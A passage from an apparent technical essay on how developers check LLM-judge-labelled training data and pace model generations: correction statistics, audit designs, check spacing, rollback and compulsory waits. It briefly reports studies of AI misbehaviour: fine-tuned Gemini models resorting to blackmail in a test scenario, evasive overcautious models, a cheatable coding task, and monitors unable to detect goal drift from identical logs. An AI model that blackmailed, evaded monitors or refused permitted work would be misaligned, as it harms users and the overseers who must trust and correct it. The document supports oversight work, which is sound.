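### Why the sample must be random

The correction works only if B is as biased on the labelled pairs as on the rest. Suppose half of the 10,000 pairs have short answers, which B judges without bias, and half have long answers, where it overrates C by 12 points, so its overall bias is 6 points. If reviewers choose their own pairs and 80% of them are short, the measured bias will be about 2.4 points, and the corrected estimate will still be 3.6 points too high. Labelling more pairs chosen this way would not remove the error. Choosing pairs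 at random avoids the problem even if no one knows that length matters.

The labels must also not have been used to tune B. If developers adjust B's instructions until it does well on the 500 pairs, its errors on those pairs will be smaller than elsewhere. Arawjo recommends tuning the judge on a separate set, and says that even informal tweaks made after looking at the disagreements break this separation. Labels that people copied from a model have a similar effect.

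Adjusting for a known bias directly, for example by discounting length, can help or hurt an LLM judge, and developers need human labels to know which. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an example of each. In a collection of summaries with human ratings, people rated longer summaries higher (the correlation was 0.79), and discounting length made it harder to find the best ones. The same adjustment helped on LLMBar, where length is misleading.

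### What a judge is worth in human labels

The basic estimate gives B's verdicts full weight, which is too much for a mediocre judge. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

This starts from the human average $\bar y$ and adjusts it by the gap between B's average on the 10,000 pairs and its average on the 500. If B rates C's answers higher in the 500 than elsewhere, the sample probably favored C slightly. A weight of 1 gives the basic estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores B.

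With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single human label and $\rho$ is the correlation between B's verdicts and people's. An estimate from human labels alone would have variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the combination is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2/(1 + n/N)}$$

human labels. If the squared correlation is 0.4, that comes to 500 / (1 − 0.4/1.05), or about 808. The 10,000 verdicts from B add as much precision as 308 more human labels would, and the margin of error falls from 4.4 points to 3.4.

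Without the weight, if B and people choose C's answer about equally often, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 640 human labels. If the squared correlation were 0.2, that number would fall to about 430, fewer than the 500 labels people supplied, so developers would do better to ignore B.

Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, uses a version of the weighted method, and the paper's rule of thumb agrees with the calculation. In simulations with 1,000 items, a squared correlation of 0.4 made human labels worth about 1.5 times as much, compared with 1.6 times in the running example. At 0.6, the gain was about 2.3 times. Below 0.2, Arawjo advises against using the judge. At 0.2, the formula predicts a gain of about 1.2 times, but the gain in the least favourable simulated case was only 1.06 times, which is hardly worth the effort.

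B would have to agree with people on about 82% of pairs to have a squared correlation of 0.4, because the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1 when the two answers in a pair win about equally often. The best judges that Zhou and colleagues tested did slightly better than that. The open-weight judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram measured averaged 57.7% agreement, which gives a squared correlation of about 0.02, and a judge at that level adds almost nothing.

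Agreement is a worse guide when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of C's answers break the specification, and B catches half of these but also flags 1% of the good answers. B then agrees with people 98% of the time, but the squared correlation between their labels is only 0.24.

### Why correction can at most halve the work

A more accurate judge reduces the number of human labels needed, but there may be no judge more accurate than the strongest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This holds however many items the judge labels.

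To see where the limit comes from, suppose B and C each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and B marks C's answer wrong whenever their answers differ.

| Mistakes that B and C share | C's answers that B marks wrong | Of these, really wrong | Squared correlation | Most that one human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.44 | 1.8 labels |
| 5 of 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.25 labels |
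| All 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 label |

In the top row, B catches every mistake but raises just as many false alarms, and developers need people to tell the mistakes from the false alarms. As both models become more accurate, the 1.8 rises towards 2 but never passes it. In the other rows, B and C share some mistakes, as language models often do, and B misses these because it would have given the same wrong answer.

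Dorner and colleagues tested how many human labels correction saves in practice on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. The savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. They exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

Without correction, such a judge can rank models in exactly the reverse order. Suppose several models all answer correctly everything that B does, and each also gets some further questions right. On yes-or-no questions, B marks every one of those further answers wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Even a judge that agrees with people 84% of the time can overrate one model by 16 points and underrate another by 16, so only a gap of more than 32 points would reliably show which model is better. To order models that differ by a point or two, developers would need agreement above 99%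 on each model.

The limit matters most for the strongest models because developers have nothing better to judge them with. It also matters more with each successful round of the running example, since C is supposed to improve and may overtake B. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by making the judging easier than the task. A weak model that has the answer key, or can run a program's tests, may well judge answers correctly more often than a strong model answers correctly. But developers have no answer key or tests to give the judge when the specification asks for an answer to be wise or tactful.

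### How many labels to ask for

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for the number of human labels a developer needs to reach a chosen precision. The table applies this formula to 10,000 pairs that B has judged, some of which people also label. It assumes that C wins about half the comparisons and uses 95% margins.

| Margin of error | Human labels alone | With B, squared correlation 0.2 | With B, 0.4 | With B, 0.6 |
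|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 380 | 310 | 230 | 160 |
| ±3 points | 1,070 | 870 | 670 | 460 |
| ±2 points | 2,400 | 2,020 | 1,590 | 1,120 |

At three minutes a pair, 670 labels take about 34 hours. More verdicts from B would barely reduce this. If people alone would need $n^*$ labels, then even with unlimited verdicts from B they still need

$$n^*(1 - \rho^2)$$

which is about 640 for a margin of 3 points and a squared correlation of 0.4. Beyond the first 10,000 pairs, a million more verdicts would save about 30 human labels. Improving B so that the squared correlation rises to 0.6 would save about 210.

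Developers have to guess the correlation before they collect the labels, usually from a pilot study, and if they guess too high, they will collect too few. A cautious team could plan for a correlation of 0.2, which would still give it enough labels if B turns out better.

These figures apply to a single average over all pairs. If 200 of the 10,000 pairs concern medicines for children, a random sample of 500 will contain about 10 of them. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each group that a team wants to compare, and evalstats gives no corrected results with fewer than 15.

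Even 30 pairs can be too few when errors would be serious. If people check $n$ random pairs and find no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). If they check 500 of the 10,000 pairs and find no errors, up to 0.6% of the 10,000, or 60 pairs, could be wrong. If they check 30 of the 200 pairs about medicines and find no errors, up to a tenth of the 200 could be wrong. A specialist could read all 200 in about 10 hours, which is a better use of time than estimating how many are wrong.

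### Which pairs should people see?

Developers can check some kinds of pairs more heavily than others without biasing the estimate, as long as every pair has a known chance of selection and they weight each label in inverse proportion to that chance. For example, they could have a specialist label all 200 pairs about medicines for children and have people label a random 300 of the other 9,800. Each label on medicines would count once, and each of the others about 33 times. The specialist's labels would then also contribute to a fair overall average.

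A similar approach can save labels when B's reliability varies. Kim considers 1,000 items split equally between a group with a squared correlation of 0.8 and a group with 0.3. To match the precision of 200 human labels, people need to label 33 items from the group where B does well and 61 from the other, 94 in all. Labelling the same share of both groups would take about 101. The saving reaches 12.9% when B is very good on one group and nearly useless on the other, but is barely above 2% when the squared correlations are 0.6 and 0.3.

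Many teams prefer to send people only the pairs on which B is unsure or several judges disagree. This finds errors efficiently, but it misses errors in the pairs people don't review. Suppose B is confident about 8,000 pairs and wrong on 5%, and unsure about 2,000 and wrong on 35%. People who read all 2,000 uncertain pairs can correct about 700 errors, but the 400 errors in the confident group remain, and reviewers can't detect them from their results. Adding judges from other companies may not help, because Kohli found that even a unanimous panel can be wrong.

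A small random sample of the confident pairs would expose the problem. If people read 1,800 of the uncertain pairs and 200 random confident ones, they leave about 70 errors among the uncertain pairs uncorrected, but they should find about 10 among the confident pairs. That gives an estimated error rate of 5%, plus or minus 3 points, or about 160 to 640 wrong verdicts among the 8,000 confident ones. Developers can then look for what the 10 errors have in common.

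### Audits that adapt as labels come in

A developer can also train a model to decide which items go to people, an arrangement often called a router. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, designed one that keeps the estimate unbiased:

1. People label items chosen purely at random until there are 30 labels.
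2. A prediction model learns from these how people answer, given the item and several judges' verdicts, and how unpredictable their answers are.
3. Each new item gets a probability of human labelling in proportion to that unpredictability, but never below a fixed minimum.
4. A random draw decides whether a person labels it.
5. The new label improves the prediction model, and the estimate weights it by the inverse of its probability.

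In a simulation with 10,000 items and three judges, the learned router needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform random selection to reach the same precision. Choosing items on which the judges were uncertain did about as well as choosing at random, and choosing items on which they disagreed did markedly worse.

Disagreement between judges measures how much the models differ, but the precision of the estimate depends on how unpredictable the human answer is. A rule that selects items by disagreement also rarely picks items on which the judges agree, so when one of those items reveals a shared error, its label gets a very large weight and makes the estimate unstable.

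The router still gave valid results when all the judges failed together. Gao and colleagues made the simulated judges respond in the wrong direction to a relevant feature on about 8% of the items, and the 95% intervals still contained the true value as often as they should. Bad judges make the method less efficient but don't bias it, because the minimum in step 3 gives every item some chance of reaching a person, however sure the judges are.

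They then used it on real data, with verdicts from three cheap judges including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In one test, they found that a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with people on about 62% of 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The table shows how many human labels each method needed for an interval 10 points wide.

| Quantity estimated | Adaptive audit | Best alternative | Saving |
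|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with people | 870 | 1,100 | 21% |
| Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Share of headlines that are misinformation | 616 | 742 | 17% |

All these methods let a team check the result after every label and stop as soon as it is precise enough. If a team did this with an ordinary 95% confidence interval, the interval would miss the true value more than 5% of the time, because the team could stop when the result looked precise by chance. Being able to stop early requires many more labels. A team that fixed the number of labels in advance and looked only once would need about 360 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any judge. In the simulations with a fixed number of items, the adaptive method's intervals were only 4% to 6% narrower than those of the best alternative.

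Adaptive audits therefore suit teams that watch a stream of data and want to stop as soon as they can, while a plain random sample is nearly as good for a single batch. Gao and colleagues also assume that human labels contain no mistakes and that the items all come from the same population. The second assumption fails whenever C replaces A, because the new pairs will differ from those people labelled before.

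### Accepting some bias to need fewer labels

An unbiased estimate can still be far off if it rests on very few labels. Some recent methods accept a small bias to reduce random error, and because they are biased, the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to them.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a model fails. Suppose B flags 12% of C's answers as failures. If human labels suggest that B flags 80% of real failures and 5% of good answers, the true failure rate is

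$$\frac{12\% - 5\%}{80\% - 5\%} \approx 9.3\%$$

But if a small sample put B's false alarm rate at 10% instead of 5%, the same calculation would give 2.9%. The researchers therefore estimate all three rates together, and keep the judge's two rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. When they also grouped items by the judge's confidence, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels.

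*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects which items people should label to estimate how well an AI judge's scores correlate with human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets and has other models score the whole dataset. It keeps the subset on which the judge's correlation with those models is closest to its correlation with them over the whole dataset, and people label only that subset. The estimate's average error was 18.7% lower than with a single random subset, and reaching the same accuracy took 32.5% fewer labels.

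Metric Match works as long as a subset that is typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how they agree with people. If the models share an error, comparing them doesn't help find a subset that reveals it. Metric Match is a sensible way to compare draft versions of a judge with few human labels. For a decision such as whether to release C, a plain random sample is safer because it doesn't depend on other models.

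### Using human labels to correct training

The methods so far correct an estimate but leave B's 10,000 labels unchanged, so C would still learn from B's mistakes. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to correct the training itself.

At each step, training computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights. ABC-Align computes three of them: $g_{\text{human}}$ from human labels on a small batch, $g_{\text{B}}$ from B's labels on the same batch, and $G_{\text{B}}$ from B's labels on a much larger one. It combines them as

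$$g = g_{\text{B}} + a\,(g_{\text{human}} - g_{\text{B}}) + b\,(G_{\text{B}} - g_{\text{B}})$$

With $a = 1$, this is prediction-powered inference applied to training. The average step is the one that human labels would give, but it is noisy because the human batch is small, and more labels from B can't remove that noise. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the model learns from B's labels alone, with little noise and all of B's bias. The best value when B has labelled a great many items is

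$$a = \frac{\text{bias}^2}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}}$$

where the bias is B's and the noise is the part that comes from the small human batch. If the squared bias is 1 and the noise is 3, $a$ is 0.25 and B's labels dominate. With ten times as many human labels, the noise falls to 0.3 and $a$ rises to 0.77. The method estimates suitable values during training.

Frankel and colleagues first trained a reward model on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, using about 78,000 human comparisons. They kept the human labels for some pairs and simulated teacher labels for the rest by flipping the human choice at random. With human labels on 1% of the pairs and a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time, the reward model agreed with people on 77% of new pairs. Agreement was 70% with the unbiased correction and 64% with human labels alone.

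Random flips are an easy case because the errors partly cancel out, so the researchers also used real models as teachers. These models' errors depended on features such as length and formatting. People labeled 5% of the pairs in these tests. The figures are the percentages of new pairs on which the trained reward model agreed with people.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Human and teacher labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
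|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| 74% | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| 66% | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| 50% (untrained) | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Simply pooling the labels made results worse when the teacher was poor, while the corrected methods did no worse than human labels alone. But in the last row, ABC-Align gained 5 points even with an untrained teacher, which has no information about people's preferences. Some of the method's advantage must come from something other than the teacher's information, perhaps from steadier training steps. That makes it harder to tell how much of the gain in the other rows comes from correcting the teacher.

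ABC-Align also did best when the researchers trained language models directly. With direct preference optimisation and human labels on 5% of pairs, the ABC-Align model ranked 72% of new pairs as people did. A model trained only on human labels, which covered 30% of pairs, reached 68%. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with a reliable check on 5% of the prompts, the ABC-Align model solved 72.1% of new problems, about 1.5 to 2 points more than with the unbiased correction. All the trained models were small, and nobody has reported whether the gains hold for models as large as those of leading laboratories.

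ABC-Align's weakness for oversight is that $a$ responds to B's average bias. If B judges most pairs well but misjudges many about medicines for children, its average bias may be small. ABC-Align would then set $a$ low and let most of the medical errors through, even though people had labelled some of those pairs correctly. Developers could set $a$ separately for subjects where mistakes are dangerous, or replace B's labels there with human ones. They would also need a second set of human labels to test C, because C has already learned from the first.

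## Where should checks be placed, and how often?

A developer can use human labels to test judge B, review the 10,000 pairs or test C, but rarely has the budget to do all three thoroughly. The developer also has to decide how much work may pass between checks. Frequent checks slow the pipeline down, while a single check at the end may come after a mistake in the first step has spoiled all the later work.

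### How many steps between checks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a simple formula for the spacing, which they developed mainly for AI agents that carry out long chains of tasks. Suppose each step is correct with a probability of at least $p$, as long as all the steps before it were correct. A stretch of $L$ steps is then wholly correct with a probability of at least $p^L$. If the developer wants this to be at least $t$, the longest stretch allowed is

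$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln t}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, that is 13 steps. Thirteen steps are all correct at least 51.3% of the time, while for 14 the guarantee drops to 48.8%. The answer depends heavily on both numbers.

| Chance that a step is correct | Steps allowed, $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.9$ | $t = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 | 0 |
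| 99% | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 | 10 |

The zero means even a single step falls short of the target. A 50% target is less reckless than it sounds, because it applies to the work before the check corrects any errors.

Li and colleagues work through a task of 100 steps. With no checks at all, the guarantee that every step is correct is only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. A check after every 13 steps makes eight checks, the last of them after a shorter stretch. If each check repairs a faulty stretch with probability $q = 0.99$, the work is correct after a given check with a probability of at least

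$$0.513 + 0.487 \times 0.99 = 0.995$$

All eight checks then succeed with a probability of at least $0.995^8$ (0.962 using the unrounded figure for each check), so the risk that any of them fails is at most 3.8%. If the checks repair only 80% of faulty stretches, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 56% for that risk.

Moving the checks closer together wouldn't help much. Checking after every two steps would require 50 checks, and the limit would become 4.8% for the better checks and 63% for the worse ones, because each extra check is another chance to miss something. By this measure, a developer with time to spare should improve the checks before adding more.

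Li and colleagues warn that the upper limit of only 1% for a single check at the very end is not a reason to drop the other seven, since the limits for one check and for eight apply to different events. The figure for eight checks includes any failure along the way, even one that a later check repairs. The figure for one check also depends on the assumption that a run of 100 steps, with about five faulty ones on average, is as easy to repair as a run of 13.

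### Where a training pipeline breaks the assumptions

The whole calculation assumes that the work starts in a correct state and that the chance $p$ is the same at every step, whatever correct path led to it. It also assumes that checks never spoil correct work and that the chance $q$ of a repair is the same at every check, provided the earlier checks succeeded. Damage that nobody can undo counts as an error even if someone notices it later. The formula for spacing doesn't require the steps to be independent.

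A pipeline like the running example can violate most of these assumptions. A judge biased towards long answers goes wrong in every round, rather than having a 5% chance of going wrong in each. Replacing A with C changes $p$. Checks can spoil correct work, because reviewers sometimes overturn correct verdicts. Every batch also contains some wrong labels, so the developer has to choose how many a batch can have and still count as "correct".

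The chance $q$ of a repair may also be lower than it seems, because checks in a pipeline tend to share blind spots. If the only fault in one of every ten faulty stretches is a hidden trait that no check can detect, and the checks repair 99% of the rest, the limit for the 100-step task rises from 3.8% to 35%.

Li and colleagues accept that developers can measure $p$ and $q$ only in their own systems, and they don't assume adding a person guarantees a high $q$. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The formula is therefore most useful as a rough guide. If a step is one stage of a round, such as setting up B or training C, and each stage goes right 95% of the time, a target of 90% allows two stages between checks.

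### What a check has to bring in

The same paper proves that if two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, and so gets one wrong. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. For example, a made-up reference can look just like a real one, and only a literature search will tell them apart.

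In the running example, an answer may give a child's dose that was right until the guideline changed. The text is the same before and after the change, so a panel of judges reading only the pair can't settle the matter, however capable they are. Someone has to supply the current guideline. (A judge that happens to know the new guideline has outside information of its own, but developers would still need to test whether it does.)

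Li and colleagues also prove that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system will keep its goal forever. They imagine a system that simulates another program and switches goals if that program ever stops. Deciding whether the system keeps its goal would mean deciding whether the program stops, which Alan Turing proved no general procedure can do. They conclude that checks have to continue while a system runs. The proof concerns all possible programs and an unlimited future, so it does not rule out testing a particular model over a limited period.

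### Six places to check

The table gives an illustrative budget for one round of the running example, at three minutes a pair.

| Check | People's time | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 12.5 hours: five people apply a draft to the same 50 pairs | The wording changes |
| Judge before use | 35 hours: 500 random pairs, plus a specialist on 200 about medicines for children | The judge, its instructions or the model writing the answers changes |
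| Training data | 15 hours: 300 random pairs | Every round |
| Trial run on a small model | 5 hours: 100 of its answers | The teacher, the filters or the mix of data changes |
| Trained student | 34 hours: 670 comparisons of C with A | Every round |
| Decision to let C write the next data | 4 hours: two people review the results | Every round |

This comes to about 105 hours, a fifth of the time needed to read all 10,000 pairs. It excludes computing costs, which become much larger once training starts.

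Checking the specification catches vague and missing rules before they affect any labels. If the five people disagree about when an answer should recommend seeing a doctor, B will probably apply that clause inconsistently too. This check can't catch a rule that everyone understands but that is a bad idea. For example, Anthropic's instruction to prefer the more harmless answer was clear enough, but it still produced evasive models.

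How much checking is needed depends on the task. When a program can verify every answer, as in arithmetic, Li and colleagues would put nearly all the human effort into the rules and the verifying program, and almost none into individual outputs. When people can check only samples, Li and colleagues would put the effort into designing the audit, which means deciding which items to sample and where the reference labels come from. A single pipeline usually contains both kinds of task.

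Testing the judge before use catches biases and misread clauses while they can still be fixed by changing the instructions. It reveals little about the quality of A's answers, and its results go out of date. Li and colleagues point out that the right label for an input can change even when the inputs look the same, so monitoring the inputs won't detect the change.

The quality of these checks depends partly on what reviewers see. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a Google DeepMind study in which people verified facts in AI output. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but seeing details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. A reviewer testing B might therefore get the relevant guideline and clause, but not B's explanation.

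### Gemini's fine-tuning data

Reading the training data catches duplicates, falsehoods and missing subjects before anyone pays for training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) suggests that the training data is an especially important place to check. It compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Gemini's usual mix of example answers. The production models had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

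The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which the model could cheat. The researchers also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The results were very similar throughout. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that fine-tuning was a good stage at which to intervene in Gemini's behaviour.

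Google DeepMind does not extend the claim to other model families and says it may stop being true of Gemini. AI raters did much of the scoring, and many of the problems they flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. Readers of the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may have been weak, or that the tests may have missed the changes it made. One reader asked how much of the effect came from pretraining, which the comparison can't show because both kinds of model had been pretrained.

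The finding also concerns example answers that a model imitates, whereas C in the running example learns from B's choices between answers. The experiment doesn't show how much safety behaviour comes from that second kind of data. OpenAI's goblins, which began with a reward, show that later stages can matter a great deal.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) reports that when fine-tuning data causes a problem, deleting the offending examples often works badly. The researchers studied three traits in fine-tuned Gemini models: negative emotion when users repeatedly told them they were wrong, doubt that the year was really 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

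Researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's own training data, which two other models had written. Negative emotion depended little on which model wrote the answers, but it fell when the prompts changed.

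They then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, they were the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play.

| Answers to the suspect prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo data | Present |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

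Replacing 5% to 7% of the answers removed a trait, while deleting the same items had almost no effect. The researchers don't know why. Milder examples of the behaviour may have remained in the rest of the data, or the student may have inferred a general character from everything else Gemini wrote. They consider subliminal learning an unlikely explanation because teacher and student started from different weights.

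These results are preliminary, and the researchers chose the groups of prompts largely by guesswork, but the results still affect how a developer should respond to a data check. If reviewers find 540 suspect answers in a batch, the developer should consider having a different teacher answer those prompts again, and should not assume that a model trained on the cleaned dataset will be free of the problem.

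### Trial runs, the student and its successor

A trial run on a small model tests that assumption with little compute. It catches effects that appear only after training, such as a trait that remains even though a filter removed the visible examples of it. Tracing the cause of an effect takes more compute, because each possible cause needs its own run. Google DeepMind did four runs for most of the groups of prompts it tested.

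A clean result from a small model can be misleading. Olmo hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but Google DeepMind thinks this was probably because it wasn't capable enough. It rarely recognised the opportunity. A small trial model is also likely to start from different weights than C, so it may not pick up a hidden trait that C would acquire from the same data. A short training run on C's own base model would be a better test for such traits, but it would cost more.

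Testing the trained student is the first check on the weights that people will use. It catches problems from any earlier stage, including the reward, but a failure may mean repeating the training. The test should happen before staff use the model widely, because an internal model with access to code and data can do harm without being released to the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes one such check, a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before deploying agents more broadly inside the company.

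Many automated tests can be run in a day, but people can't read much in that time. Ten people working eight hours each, at three minutes per answer, would read 1,600 answers, which is probably too few to catch a rare fault.

The decision to let C write data for its successor deserves its own check, even if C has passed the others. Once C starts writing that data, a fault that had affected only C can spread through 10,000 new pairs and into the next model, where it is harder to trace. Li and colleagues recommend a check before any serious action that can't be reversed, regardless of what the spacing formula allows. Reviewers should compare C with A on each important subject as well as overall, and ask whether anyone has explained the differences. The check delays the work, and the project goes without the better data that C might have written in the meantime.

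### Tracing and undoing mistakes

Finding a fault in C is of limited use if nobody can tell where it came from. A provenance record for each pair makes it possible to trace the fault. The record would contain the source of the prompt, the version of A that wrote the answers, the versions of B and the specification that produced the verdict, and every filter the pair passed. It should also show whether a person labelled the pair and, if so, whether they had already seen B's verdict.

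If developers later discover that one version of B misjudged medical questions, a record of which model produced each item lets them find every pair that version labelled and every model trained on those pairs. They also need this record to replace one teacher's answers with another's, as Google DeepMind did. The record takes little storage, but getting people to keep it is hard, since the teams that Kapania and colleagues interviewed rarely made documentation a priority.

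Judges need version numbers too. B's behaviour depends on its weights, its instructions and the specification, so changing any of these creates a new judge. If B runs on another company's service, the model may change without the developer doing anything, unless the service allows a fixed version.

Suppose a new version of B agrees with people on 86% of the 10,000 pairs instead of 84%, and changes its verdict on 900 of them. Agreement rose by 200 pairs, so the new version corrected about 550 verdicts and got 350 wrong that used to be right. People should look at a sample of the changed verdicts before adopting the new version. Developers should also keep the old version and score both A and C with it. Otherwise, an apparent improvement from A to C might only reflect a more lenient judge.

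A held-back human test set consists of prompts and human judgements that the developer never uses to train a model, adjust a judge or choose a filter. People can label pairs in advance to test B, and can prepare prompts and criteria in advance to test C, but they have to judge each new set of C's answers. The developer must also keep the test prompts out of the seeds that A expands, or C may train on close copies of the test.

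Such a set becomes less reliable as developers reuse it to choose between models. If they compare 20 equally good versions of C with A, using 500 new human labels for each, the best of the 20 will look about 4 points better than it is, just by luck. To measure that version accurately, they need labels on prompts they didn't use to choose it. They can divide the set into sealed batches and open one for each decision to replace A.

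Rollback means returning to an earlier model, judge or dataset. It is easy while the earlier version still exists and the newer model hasn't replaced it. If the newer model has already written data for another model, the developer may have to discard that model as well. Each round that passes before someone finds the fault therefore adds another round of work to repeat. Pipelines that restart from the same base model each time are easier to repair than those that continue from the previous weights, because the fault can persist in fewer places.

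Restoring an earlier version of the model isn't enough if the AI judge caused the fault, since training the next model with the same judge would repeat the mistake. Somebody also needs the authority to order a rollback. It helps to agree beforehand on the results that would trigger one, because after months of training a team will have strong reasons to decide that a fault is tolerable.

### Waiting before the next generation

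A developer in a hurry may start using C before the checks are finished. A compulsory wait prevents this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment.

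Amodei also proposed a law requiring all frontier developers to wait longer, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. The purpose is to keep AI models from building one successor after another without human intervention or understanding. In the running example, C would have to wait before writing data meant to make the next model more capable, though the rule might not cover data meant only to make it safer.

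Critics object that 14 days is very little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that six more generations separate current models from one that its developers can no longer stop. Even if all progress stopped during the waits, they would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström also criticises Anthropic for adopting the longer wait only if its competitors do the same.

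Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median estimates, with wide uncertainty, from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement.

| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
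|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland calls the shorter wait "non-negligible" and useful practice, but recommends waits longer than 90 days. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

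Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei described this as "very substantial". Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimated delay is much shorter than the postponement partly because other research continues in the meantime.

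These objections concern how much time a wait adds before AI becomes dangerous, but its value as a checkpoint depends on what people do during it. Two people could complete the 105 hours of checks in the running example in seven working days, so 14 days would be enough if the checks went well. But that would leave little time to retrain C after a serious fault, and OpenAI needed months to trace its goblins. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow for more of that work, provided that people use the time and can extend the wait after a bad result.

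## Must people have the final say, and who is responsible for the result?

A compulsory wait gives people time to check model C, but it doesn't determine which decisions people must make. There are three reasons for human checks: the pipeline lacks some of the information it needs, only people or their institutions are entitled to set its standard, and someone has to be accountable for the result. Each reason justifies a different amount of human work, and none requires a person to read all 10,000 pairs.

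### What the pipeline's own records can't settle

The argument from information starts with a proof by Li and colleagues that a monitor can't tell two runs apart if their records are identical. A record is every input, output and log the system can read.

In their example, a coding agent has to update one of a company's services, which it reaches through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service that gives exactly the same responses, the agent updates the wrong service and its logs show nothing wrong. If the service had an authenticated identifier, a program could check it to confirm which service the agent had reached.

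Similarly, in the running example, people could approve an amendment to the specification on Monday, but nobody updates the file that judge B reads. On Tuesday, B would then label 10,000 pairs by the old rules, and the record would be the same as if nobody had amended anything. A program could find the mistake simply by comparing the file with a register of approved versions.

Let $\sigma$ be the record, $Z$ some information from outside it, and $Y$ whether the system kept its goal. A correct verdict on $Y$ based on $\sigma$ and $Z$ is possible if and only if any two possible runs with the same $\sigma$ and $Z$ also have the same $Y$. This condition doesn't require $Z$ to come from a person, so it can come from a sensor, a database or a set of trusted labels.

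The proof also applies to a human monitor who reads only the record and knows nothing else about the matter. Adding a reviewer helps only if the reviewer knows or looks up something the record doesn't contain.

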